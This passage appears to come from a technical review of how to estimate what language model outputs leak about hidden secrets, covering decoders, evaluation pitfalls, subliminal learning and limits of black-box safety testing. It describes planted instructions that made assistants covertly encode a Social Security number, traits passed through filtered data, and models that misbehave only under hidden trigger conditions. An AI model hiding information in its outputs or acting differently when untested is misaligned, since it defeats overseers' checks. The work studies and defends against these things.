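The adaptive decoder produced the 82% for Opus, compared with 44% for fixed requests. For Gemini, it did worse than fixed requests, at 23% compared with 44%. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing and the two-turn conversations leaked almost nothing that these decoders could detect.

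Each figure in the table is the best result across all combinations of request, decoder and number of replies. If the researchers used the test secrets to choose the combination, they were more likely to pick one that did well by luck. Suppose nothing leaks and an evaluator tries 90 independent combinations on 100 one-digit secrets. Each combination will guess about 10% of the secrets correctly, but the best will typically reach 18%. Luck of this size could explain the 19% that the decoders reached on the first digit of GPT-5.4 nano's eight-digit secrets, but not a success rate of 100%.

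For the other seven models, that first-digit figure was above 30%, which is too high to be chance. One of the seven is Grok 4.1 Fast, which Fairoze and colleagues elsewhere describe as never exceeding chance at four digits or more. An average over all eight digits can miss a leak in the first digit.

### Secret values shared between training and test

With a thousand draws from 100 two-digit numbers, each number appears about ten times, so every two-digit secret in the test also occurred in training, although with different replies. This is acceptable for estimating the Bayes risk, which assumes a guesser who knows how the model behaves under every secret. But a decoder could succeed by memorizing a separate pattern for each number, which would not work for longer secrets.

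When the numbers had four digits, only five of the 98 distinct test values had occurred in training. The decoders still recovered 44% of Opus's numbers from fixed requests, so they must have learned something more general than individual values.

In a later test, Fairoze and colleagues kept ten two-digit values out of training and used one decoder per model. The decoders recovered 70% of the digits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43% for Opus, and 11%, close to chance, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best result for Sonnet in the main experiment was 98.5%. The unseen values may not be the only reason for the drop, because in the main experiment they also searched for the best request and decoder.

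The same decoders were then tested on replies the models wrote under differently worded instructions. For Opus, accuracy rose to 64% when a long formal policy protected the number and fell to 5% when the instruction was a single casual line. The decoder was not retrained, so the 5% could mean that the leak had changed form instead of disappearing. However, Opus also stopped avoiding its number under the casual wording, which suggests that the leak was smaller.

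### Digit counts and embeddings on the same replies

The main experiment reports only the best decoder for each model. Fairoze and colleagues compared counting with the alternatives in a separate test, using 178 real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They hid a single digit and tested several simple decoders on 80 held-out episodes, each pairing a prompt with a secret. xAI had retired both Grok models by then, so six models remained.

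The table gives the percentage of digits that three of the decoders guessed correctly, with 95% Wilson confidence intervals in brackets. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Model | Digit counts | Sentence embeddings | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.3 (10–26) | 62.5 (52–72) | 53.8 (43–64) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 (59–79) | 12.5 (7–22) | 57.5 (47–68) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.8 (20–39) | 86.3 (77–92) | 68.8 (58–78) |
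| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3 (18–37) | 33.8 (24–45) | 52.5 (42–63) |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8 (12–29) | 10.0 (5–19) | 41.3 (31–52) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11.3 (6–20) | 22.5 (15–33) | 22.5 (15–33) |

An evaluator who only counted digits would have found no significant leak in Opus, and one who only used embeddings would have found none in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In both cases the other decoder was right more than half the time. The two decoders' accuracies differed by 46 and 58 percentage points, far more than sampling error could produce with 80 episodes.

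Reply length was the only measure that beat chance for all six models, but another decoder did better for Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite. A low result from one decoder is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if the same decoder found a large leak in another model. Each decoder gives only a lower bound, so the sensible estimate is the highest one, after correcting for the number of decoders tried.

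In one of two controls, Fairoze and colleagues removed every digit from the replies before computing length, style and embeddings. The results hardly changed. For Opus, the result from embeddings fell from 62.5% to 61.3%, and for GPT-5.4, the result from length stayed at 41.3%. These decoders were therefore not simply finding the secret digit in the text, although the filter would not remove a number written as a word, such as "seven".

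In the other control, they shuffled the secrets among the training examples and retrained the same decoders. A success rate well above 10% would then indicate a fault in the procedure. None of the 42 results was significantly above chance. The highest was 16.3%, the same figure as for digit counts on Opus. Without a leak, a single test reaches that figure about 5% of the time, but at least one of 42 independent tests would reach it about 90% of the time.

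The same caution applies to the 42 tests on the real secrets. With a Bonferroni correction, a result has to reach 22.5% to be significant. Four of the results that Fairoze and colleagues mark as significant fall below that threshold, but every model still has at least one significant result.

### What a result at chance means

Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder on increasing numbers of two-digit secrets to find out how much data it needs. Accuracy stopped rising at 200 to 400 training secrets for Opus and the two Gemini models, and stayed at chance throughout for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The researchers label these secrets "unique", but only 100 two-digit values exist, so the counts must include repeats.

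They conclude that the channel limits the two models at chance, meaning that the replies contain too little information about the secret for more samples to help. The flat curve shows only that one kind of decoder failed to improve over one range of sample sizes. A lookup classifier produces the same flat line on its first thousand samples from system B, even though that system's outputs reveal the secret completely.

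If another decoder beat chance on the same replies, the claim would be false, because the replies would contain information that the first decoder could not use.

GPT-5.4 nano's one-digit result gives a reason to doubt that the model resists leaking two-digit secrets. In the test with real prompts, the length of its replies, after removing digits, identified the one-digit secret 26.3% of the time. Without a leak, a result this high would occur about once in 35,000 tests, so it remains significant after correcting for 42 tests. A model could leak one-digit secrets without leaking two-digit ones. But Fairoze and colleagues also write that both resistant models leak at two digits in the main experiment, which conflicts with their statement that no budget they tried raised these models above chance. Running the reply-length decoder on the two-digit data would be a natural next test.

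More data would also be cheap for this model. At August 2026 prices, 10,000 queries cost $3.47 for GPT-5.4 nano, $134 for Opus and $523 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini costs the most because it writes about eight times as many reasoning tokens as visible ones, and the customer pays for both. Ten thousand queries give ten replies to one request for each of 1,000 secrets, so trying all 18 requests takes 180,000 queries. The adaptive method needs 200,000 queries for a four-digit secret, which cost about $5,000 for Opus and $11,400 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

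### When cross-entropy exceeds the no-leakage baseline

Fairoze and colleagues also report what they call channel entropy, which is actually the decoder's log-loss (cross-entropy) summed over the digits of the secret. On a two-digit secret, a decoder that gives every digit the same probability scores 6.64 bits, and a perfect one scores 0. In the test with different instructions, the decoder for GPT-5.4 nano scored between 10.65 and 11.52 bits, which is worse than uniform guessing.

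A score above the baseline is possible because cross-entropy has two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy remaining after the reply + average divergence of the decoder's probabilities from the true ones

The first part cannot exceed 6.64 bits, but the second has no upper limit. At least 4.0 bits of the decoder's score must therefore come from its own errors. If nothing leaks, a decoder that gives 91% probability to one digit and 1% to each of the others scores about 6.0 bits per digit, or 12.0 for two digits. Such a score shows that a decoder is overconfident, but not whether a better one would find a leak.

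That decoder's accuracy was also below chance, at 4% to 6% of digits. Accuracy reliably below chance can reveal a leak, but the small test set is a simpler explanation here. The ten test numbers contain only twenty digits, so a decoder that ignored the replies and always gave the same answer would score 5% if that answer matched one of those digits.

Cross-entropy can also make a successful decoder look weak, because a decoder can predict the right secret every time while giving it only a moderate probability. For Opus's two-digit secrets, the best success rate was 100%, but the lowest cross-entropy was 2.06 bits.

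### User memories: a trained classifier and an untrained judge

A number is an artificial secret, so Fairoze and colleagues also tested facts about a person. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random subsets of 15 memories from a user profile and asked it for routine documents, such as an email explaining changes in productivity. They then trained a small language model to tell from the document whether a particular memory had been in the context. For comparison, they gave the same documents to DeepSeek-R1, which they had not trained for the task, and prompted it to look for explicit repetition of the memory.

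| | True positives | False positives | Advantage (difference) | True positives at 2.4% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 | 14.0% |
| Untrained judge | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 | 8.2% |

If each memory is present half the time, these advantages correspond to success rates of 66% and 53%. Much of the difference arises because the judge reports memories less readily than the classifier. At the same false-positive rate, the classifier detects 1.7 times as many memories as the judge does.

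A single result from the classifier is still weak evidence. Its true-positive rate is twice its false-positive rate, so a positive result only doubles the odds that the memory was in the context. In one example, the classifier correctly detected a memory about two books on adoption from an email that never discussed the books. This does not prove that the memory affected the email, because the classifier also wrongly detects almost a third of absent memories.

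The comparison also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because it was asked only to find repetition. It might have done better if asked to guess from indirect clues. All the results come from a single user profile.

### SNEAK: judges that guess

In Avsian and Heck's SNEAK benchmark, a writer has to give a hint that an ally who knows the secret word will recognize, but that doesn't let an outsider identify the word. Three open language models, not trained for this task, play the outsider and try to guess the word.

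| Source of the hint | Leakage (0–100) | Usefulness to the ally (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 | 99 |
| A synonym of the secret | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 63 |
| Human participants | 34 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 15 |

Gemini's low score is not a success at keeping secrets, since its hints told the ally little as well.

The average probability that a judge gives the true word is a lower bound on vulnerability. A guesser that picked each word with the judge's probability would have this success rate, and vulnerability is the highest success rate any guesser can achieve. SNEAK's rescaled score isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound because it replaces negative values with 0.

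The three judges ranked the hint writers almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. Judges can agree because they all miss the same clues, so Avsian and Heck also gave 117 games to people and collected five guesses per game. Individual guesses were right 45% of the time, and the most common guess in each game was right 68% of the time. The judges' first choice matched the most common human guess in 67% of games, but the correlation between the judges' probability for the secret word and the share of people who chose it was only 0.39.

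An untrained judge is better suited to SNEAK than to the secret numbers, because a hint relies on word meanings that any reader of English knows. How a model's reply length changes when its secret is 7 instead of 3 is specific to that model, so a decoder has to learn it from samples.

### Which model wrote the text?

When the secret is the identity of the model, a judge that was not trained for the task may still have seen the relevant quirks in its earlier training. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), language models had to pick the author of a text from ten models and scored close to the 10% expected by chance. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave newer models texts by 34 models from 11 companies and asked them to name the source without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and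 OpenAI.

For the other eight companies, its accuracy was 20%, and the best judge, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 35%. The three strongest judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. Opus 5.5 never identified the exact model for texts by models from 2026. So an untrained judge can be nearly perfect on familiar sources and confidently wrong on others, and a test that uses only familiar sources does not reveal these errors.

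Trained classifiers don't depend on such prior knowledge. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected replies from eight models to 799 prompts and trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on several kinds of features to identify which model wrote each reply. They put all replies to the same prompt in the same set, either training or test. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

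| Features | Original replies | Paraphrased, without formatting or punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and short character sequences | 80.1% | 53.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 66.0% | 41.9% |
| All features together | 81.4% | 55.9% |

Counting works here because words and short character sequences recur across thousands of replies. With about 6,400 replies, the margin of error is roughly one percentage point, so sampling error doesn't explain counting's lead over embeddings.

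The embeddings may have done worse because they came from a fixed network that had not been trained for this task. In Sun and colleagues' five-model test, a network fine-tuned on the task was right 97.1% of the time. Logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs reached 85.5% on the same task, according to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026).

How much a reply reveals about its author also depends on the request. When Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on a new set of prompts, it identified the author of 88% of creative texts but only 36% of rewritten ones, where the original text leaves the model fewer choices. Changes to the models also make identification harder. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) presents a method that learns a text model for each family of language models and picks the family under which a new text is most likely. It was right 74%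 of the time when both the subject area and the model versions were new, nine percentage points more than the best alternative.

### Was a text in the training data?

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model on private data and release only synthetic text it generates. The secret is then whether a particular text was in the private data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted test texts (canaries) in a set of film reviews and looked for traces of them in synthetic reviews.

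One of their methods counts pairs of adjacent words in the synthetic reviews and scores each canary by its probability under those counts, which gave an AUC of 0.741. Another compares each canary's embedding with those of the most similar synthetic reviews and reached 0.586, so here too counting small pieces worked better than a fixed measure of similarity. Ignoring sampling error, the bound that links AUC to total variation distance implies that the best guesser succeeds at least 64% of the time based on the first result and at least 54% based on the second.

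In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) compared pair counts with a trained language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on company emails that included 3,000 canaries, and held out 3,000 similar texts. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate 100,000 synthetic emails. Their new attack fine-tunes a second copy of Gemma on these emails and measures how much this raises the probability it assigns to each canary.

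The table gives the share of planted canaries that each attack detected, for one type of canary:

| Copies of each canary | False positives allowed | Pair counts | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 11.2% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 10% | 11.0% | 14.3% |

With ten copies and a 10% false positive rate, the fine-tuned model would be right about 77% of the time and pair counts about 51%, if a canary were equally likely to be in or out of the training data. An evaluator who relied on pair counts would therefore have missed nearly the whole leak. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a canary can make related words and topics slightly more common throughout the synthetic emails. A language model can combine these small changes, but pair counts cover only the canary's own word pairs.

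In the paper's description of the attack, the second model trains only on synthetic emails, but the pseudocode also lists the canaries among its training inputs. Training on the canaries would make the test invalid, because the model would recognize texts it had just seen directly. The weak results for three copies suggest that the mistake is in the pseudocode, since a model trained directly on the canaries for five passes would probably have recognized many more of them.

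The pair counts also did worse here than in the film-review study, partly because Meeus and colleagues calibrated their scores with four extra models, fine-tuned with different sets of canaries. Mitchell and colleagues used no such models for either attack and expect that both attacks would do better with them.

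## When an estimate on a language model can be trusted

A decoder that beats chance on new data normally proves a leak, because the best possible guesser does at least as well. This requires that nothing except the secret differs between the classes, that the test data is independent of the training data, and that the evaluator did not choose the decoder by its test score. If one of these conditions fails, an evaluation can report a leak that does not exist or exaggerate a real one. Even when all three hold, a decoder that does no better than chance proves very little.

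### Classes that differ in more than the secret

Researchers who test whether a text was in a model's training data seldom have a random sample of texts that the developer left out. They usually take "members" from sources that the developer probably used and then collect similar "non-members" from elsewhere. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, checked eight such test sets with *blind* attacks, which look only at the text and never query the model. If the two groups differed only in membership, a blind attack would do no better than chance. On all eight sets, it beat the best published attack that used a model. Five of them were:

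| Test set | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, two successive months | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |

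WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from after the start of 2023. Checking only whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 found 52.3% of the members, and a classifier that counts words found 94.7%.

Matching the two groups afterwards did not solve the problem. LAION-MI uses texts that a classifier could not easily tell apart on average, but unusual texts still revealed members. In the arXiv set, the two groups are papers from February and March 2023, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month.

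These evaluations measured leakage from the wrong baseline. The observer already has the text, so the model's leakage is the increase from the vulnerability given the text alone to the vulnerability given both the text and the model's output. If half the texts are members, the best attack on WikiMIA is right 69% of the time, or 0.47 bits above a coin toss, but the text alone allows a success rate of about 95%. The 69% is therefore no evidence of leakage. It doesn't rule leakage out either, because an attacker who combined both sources might be right 99% of the time.

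*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a related control for models trained on tables of data. It replaces the target with a model trained on entirely different data, keeps the test sets and labels the same, and counts only how far the accuracy with the target exceeds the accuracy with the replacement. This excess is better evidence than the raw accuracy, but it isn't a guaranteed lower bound on leakage, because both accuracies come from imperfect classifiers and the target's outputs may just make the difference between the two groups easier to detect.

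With a secret in the context, the evaluator can avoid the problem by drawing each secret at random and keeping everything else the same.

### Models that change during the test

Random secrets do not make an estimate trustworthy if the system changes while the evaluator collects replies. The evaluator can easily notice when a company retires a model name, as xAI did with two names during the study by Fairoze and colleagues. But a company can put a different model behind the same name, and the evaluator may never find out.

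Suppose an evaluator tests the one-digit secrets 0 to 9 in order, and the company replaces the model after the digit 4. Neither model leaks anything, but classifiers can often recognize which model wrote a reply, so a decoder can tell whether the secret is in 0–4 or 5–9. It then guesses one of five digits and is right 20% of the time instead of 10%, so the evaluator wrongly reports 1 bit of leakage.

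Collecting the replies in random order removes this false leak, because the version of the model no longer depends on the secret. The result is then an average over two models. If the model changes between the training replies and the test replies, the change can hide a real leak, because the decoder was trained on the old model's replies. An evaluator can watch for both problems by sending the same few prompts, without any secret, throughout the test and checking whether the replies change.

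### Near-duplicates across the split

BookMIA consists of passages from books, and several passages can come from the same book or author. When Das and colleagues kept all of each author's passages on the same side of the train-test split, their blind classifier's AUC fell from 91.4% to 80.3%. Part of the original score had come from features of particular books and authors, such as the names of characters.

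Language model experiments can easily have the same fault. Suppose an evaluator invents 100 users, gives half of them an illness, collects ten emails for each and puts a random tenth of the emails in the test set. Nearly every test email then has others from the same user in the training set. A decoder that recognizes users by their job or city can learn from the training emails which users are ill, and it will be right almost every time even if the illness never affected the emails. Putting all of a user's emails on the same side of the split prevents this.

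Shuffling the labels exposes the fault only if the evaluator assigns one random label to each user. All ten of a user's emails then still share a label, so the decoder can look it up and still scores near 100%, which reveals the mistake. If the evaluator instead gives each email its own random label, a user's emails no longer share one, so the shortcut disappears, the decoder drops to chance, and the procedure looks sound when it isn't.

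### The best of fifty decoders

An evaluator who tries many prompts and decoders and reports the best result will find a leak in almost any system. Suppose there are 50 decoders, each takes 80 independent tests with ten possible answers, and nothing leaks. The number of correct answers X for one decoder follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 8. The best of the 50 scores at least k unless all of them score less, so its expected score is

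E[max] = Σ_k [1 − P(X < k)^50] = 14.5

where k runs from 1 to 80. The best decoder is therefore right 18.2% of the time on average, which corresponds to 0.86 bits of leakage.

| Correct answers out of 80 | Chance for one decoder | Chance for at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (16.3%) | 5.4% | 94% |
| 15 (18.8%) | 1.2% | 46% |
| 16 (20.0%) | 0.5% | 23% |
| 18 (22.5%) | 0.08% | 4% |

To claim a leak at the usual 5% level from the best of 50 decoders, the evaluator needs that decoder to get at least 18 answers correct. Fifteen is too few, even though its 95% confidence interval of 12% to 29% excludes the chance rate of 10%, because that interval is valid only for a decoder chosen before the test.

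Decoders that share test data or features tend to make similar guesses, which lowers the expected maximum. A larger test also helps: with 800 trials for each decoder, the best of 50 would average about 12.5%. The easiest remedy is to test the winner again on new secrets. If nothing leaks, its expected score on 80 new trials is 8, regardless of how many decoders were compared.

### A leak that the judges missed

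It is harder to show that an estimate has missed a leak, because the evaluator needs another way to know that the leak exists. *Subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025, provides one. A *teacher* model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data on an unrelated subject, such as lists of numbers. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait. The *student*, which starts as a copy of the model the teacher was made from, trains on the filtered data and acquires the trait. The secret is the trait, and the output is the whole dataset.

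According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Cloud and colleagues searched the data for the trait by asking other language models to judge the data and by trying in-context learning, in which a model sees examples in its prompt instead of training on them. None of their methods detected the trait from the data alone. They also tested teachers that gave malicious answers. Scientific American reports that they filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but students of these teachers were still more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers.

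Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered number lists per student. A student based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians after training on lists from an ordinary teacher, and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher told to love Trump.

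The experiment proves that the judges missed a real leak. The two students start from the same model and differ only in their training data, so any consistent difference between them must come from the datasets. Training a student and asking for its favourite politician is therefore a much better decoder than the judges.

An ordinary trained classifier that can barely tell single lists apart might still identify the teacher from many lists. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It reached an AUC of 0.53, and they concluded that the two kinds of list are not meaningfully separable. But this classifier judged one list at a time, while the student learned from 10,000. If the AUC of 0.53 is accurate and the scores are independent and roughly normal, adding up the scores of 100 lists from the same teacher would give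 an AUC of 0.77, and 1,000 lists would give 0.99.

Counting can find part of the leak in some models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recorded how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then replaced every number in the unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies, so the new lists had none of the teacher's patterns from one number to the next. With the small open model Pythia-160M, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference that the original lists transmitted. For the OLMo models they tested, the figure was only 5% to 36%, so most of the leak in those models depended on something other than these frequencies.

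Counting also works better when the output space is smaller. When Van der Weijden and colleagues restricted the teacher to one-digit numbers, the effect grew stronger, although they had expected it to weaken because one-digit numbers leave less room to encode a trait. In 10,000 lists of ten numbers, each three-digit value appears about 100 times on average and each single digit about 10,000 times, so differences in frequency are much clearer in the student's training data. They similarly suggest that having fewer possible outputs concentrates the signal.

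### The same data for different observers

A student's failure to acquire the trait does not prove that the data is safe either. Ministral 8B, one of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested, showed almost no effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) could still read the trait from some datasets that did not change the student.

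Their method starts from the same idea as exact scoring. If the teacher's trait comes from a hidden instruction s*, and p(y|x,s) is the probability that the model gives reply y to request x under instruction s, then the average of

−log p(y|x,s)

over the teacher's replies is smallest when s = s*. Under mild conditions no other instruction does as well, so with unlimited data and computing power, the "clean" numbers identify the teacher's instruction completely.

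An observer who has the model's weights and a short list of candidate instructions can easily identify the true one. On held-out data, the average loss was 0.410 under the true instruction and 0.516 under Qwen's default one. Even if these figures are per reply rather than per token, 100 replies give odds of about 40,000 to 1 in favour of the true instruction (a log-likelihood difference of about 10.6 nats).

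Without a list of candidates, the observer has to search through all possible instructions. Hu and colleagues compared search methods on data from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven standard methods each failed in all 20 attempts to produce an instruction that named the animal. Their own method, SALVE, succeeded in 18 of 20. It first finds a list of vectors that makes the data as likely as possible when used in place of the instruction. It then prompts the model to put these vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

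The choice of features also matters. Hadley and Gultepe biased some teachers by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations, and these teachers then generated lists of numbers. The original model's average gradient on those lists correlated with the vector, but its activations on them did not.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, looked for the trait in changes to the student's weights. They trained copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task. Directions in which all the copies changed by a similar amount are likely to reflect the trait, while the others are likely to reflect the tasks. This recovered animal preferences without labels. The method returns a direction even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the evaluator still has to amplify that direction and see how the model's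 behaviour changes.

How much an observer can infer from outputs also depends on which model the observer is. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, extracted directions for ten traits from each of two models, Qwen and OLMo. Each model's directions helped it predict number lists it had written under the same traits, but OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

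Tang and colleagues found transfer between different model families, but it was weaker than transfer between copies of the same model. They compared students with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. Among the students that beat every control, the median increase in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and 2.5 points when one was Pythia and the other OLMo. Testing with another company's model may therefore give a poor estimate of how much a model's outputs could reveal to a copy of that model.

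### Leakage in principle and leakage someone can use

Encryption is the extreme case. Suppose a model's replies contain an encrypted 1,000-character English text that includes a yes-or-no secret, and the 128-bit key is unknown. A guesser with unlimited computing power can try every key, and only the right one will produce readable English, so the Bayes risk is 0. But there are 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. If the cipher is secure, which is a standard but unproved assumption, every practical decoder's error stays at 50%. Its learning curve is flat for any feasible number of samples, and trying other kinds of classifier doesn't help.

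So there are two quantities to distinguish. The vulnerability V is the success rate of the best guesser of any kind. For a given set A of guessers, such as those that can run on one computer in a week, the usable vulnerability is

V_A = max success rate of any guesser in A ≤ V

An observer's knowledge matters as much as its computing power. Anyone with the key can read the message at once, so V_A is 1 for them and 1/2 for everyone else.

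Tests of ordinary replies to ordinary requests do not cover an attacker who arranges a code in advance. In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues planted instructions that made a personal assistant encode a nine-digit Social Security number in a feature of its output that they had chosen. With Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered the first digit in 97.1% of trials and the other eight in 76.5% of those, so they recovered the whole number about 74% of the time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they recovered the whole number about 41% of the time. Neither model ever gave the number when asked directly.

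Which quantity an evaluator needs to limit depends on the safety claim. An evaluator who claims that strangers cannot learn a user's illness from the assistant's emails needs an upper limit on V_A for realistic strangers, including those who can buy thousands of replies and train a decoder. A limit on V would be sufficient but may be needlessly strict, since people safely send encrypted messages every day without one. If strangers can store the emails and the secret stays sensitive for decades, A has to include future guessers, and a limit on V becomes more useful.

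The claim that a model cannot pass hidden information to its copies needs a different set A, because the reader is then a model with the same weights. A test with human readers or another company's model gives little evidence about this claim.

Failing to find a good decoder does not set an upper limit on V, or even on V_A. Exact scoring can set one for an open-weight model. Knowledge of the system sometimes gives a better limit. For example, if the assistant never had access to the health records and saw nothing else that depended on them, its emails cannot leak them.

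### Behaviour that depends on a rare condition

All these estimates apply to the contexts and prompts in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how badly they can fail elsewhere if a model behaves differently under a hidden condition. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The condition holds for at most a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of inputs in real use.
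- The model behaves exactly like a safe model whenever the condition does not hold.
- The expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by L between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that do not.
- The evaluator draws m independent test inputs and sees only the outputs.

Under these assumptions, any estimate of the harm in real use has an average error, for either the safe or the unsafe model, of at least

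(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the probability that none of the test inputs meets the condition. In that case the evaluator sees the same outputs from both models. Their true harm differs by at least δL, so no single estimate can be close to the true value for both.

Suppose the condition holds for one test input in 1,000 but for half of all inputs in real use, and L is 1. The minimum error is 0.113 after 100 queries and 0.046 after 1,000. An evaluator needs 1,000 queries on average to find one input where the condition holds, and about 3,000 (2,996 by Srivastava's formula) for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

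Measuring a leak that occurs only under a certain condition takes far more samples than meeting the condition once. Suppose the model's replies reveal a yes-or-no secret when the condition holds and are independent of it otherwise. The best guesser is right 75% of the time in real use but only 50.05% of the time on the test inputs. That is 0.05 points above chance, and getting a 95% margin of error that small takes about 3.8 million trials. An evaluator who recognizes the special replies needs fewer trials, but a decoder still needs several of those replies to learn what they mean, and collecting ten takes about 10,000 queries.

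Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava constructs conditions so irregular that each new query meets them with probability ε, whatever the evaluator has learned from earlier queries. The error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is 0.0002 for m = 100 queries with the same ε and L. The bound is small because such a condition is, on average, as rare in real use as among the evaluator's queries.

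Cryptography can produce a condition that test inputs almost never meet but every input in use does. In another of Srivastava's constructions, each input is a pair of n-bit strings, x and π, and the model misbehaves only if f(π) = x, where f is a *trapdoor function* that nobody can practically reverse without a secret key. A random pair meets the condition with probability 2^(−n). Someone with the key can find a matching π for any x, and so can make every input in use meet it. The evaluator must also be unable to compute f, since otherwise they could find an input that meets the condition by choosing any π and computing x from it.

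The theorems describe worst cases, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary models behave this way. Leakage does depend on context, though. GPT-5.4, for example, leaked numbers from a short context but not from a cluttered memory file. The bounds do not depend on the size of the output space and hold even if the model can answer only "yes" or "no". They also do not invalidate positive results, because a leak that a decoder found in one set of contexts is real in those contexts. But an evaluator who finds no leak in the tested contexts cannot conclude that there is none in use, unless the evaluator has sampled contexts as they occur in use or has some other reason to exclude hidden conditions. An evaluator who suspects a particular condition can test it on purpose, which makes it common in the test.

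### Which check catches which error

No single check covers both directions of error:

| Check | What it catches | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Control without the secret, or with a model that never saw the data | Classes that differ in something else; a model that changed during the test | Leaks the decoder misses |
| Shuffled labels | Faults in the procedure; lucky results, if every step is repeated | Real differences between the classes that have nothing to do with the secret |
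| Planted leak of known size | A decoder too weak, or a sample too small, for that kind of leak | Leaks of another kind |
| Held-out secrets | Decoders that only memorized individual values | Classes that differ in something else |
| Fresh test set after selection | A best result that was only luck | Flaws that both test sets share; missed leaks |
| Several estimators | A weak decoder or the wrong features | Leaks that all of them miss |
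| Learning curve | Too few samples, if accuracy is still rising | Leaks that appear only after the last point |
| Confidence interval | Chance variation in the test | A wrong baseline, dependent samples or a weak decoder |

Some of these checks can mislead. A decoder that fails on held-out secrets may still have found a real leak. A test with shuffled labels would have missed the date confound in WikiMIA, because shuffling also breaks the link between membership and dates.

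Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students with different settings and counted how many beat every control, instead of reporting only the best one. When Pythia teachers and students differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 5,010 students beat every control, or 19% of the runs. Tang and colleagues then randomly shuffled the labels "student" and "control" 20,000 times, and the count exceeded 586 in only 5% of the shuffles. Each shuffle covers all the runs, so the comparison accounts for the luck of trying so many settings.

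The most direct way to check a negative result is to plant a leak and see whether the test detects it. For example, an evaluator can take a model that holds a random digit and alter one in ten of its replies so that the opening phrase encodes the digit. A perfect decoder would then be right 19% of the time, on all of the altered replies and 10% of the rest. With 80 test replies, a significant result requires at least 14 correct answers, and even a perfect decoder would reach that only about two-thirds of the time. A test of that size can therefore easily miss a leak that raises accuracy 9 percentage points above chance.

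Subliminal data can serve as a subtler planted leak. Hu and colleagues mixed it with unrelated data, and SALVE identified the trait in every mixture that still changed the student's behaviour. An evaluator could dilute such data step by step to find the weakest leak that a decoder detects. The result would apply only to leaks of that kind. A decoder that counts digits may detect a planted change in digit frequencies at very low concentrations but miss a secret that affects only reply length.
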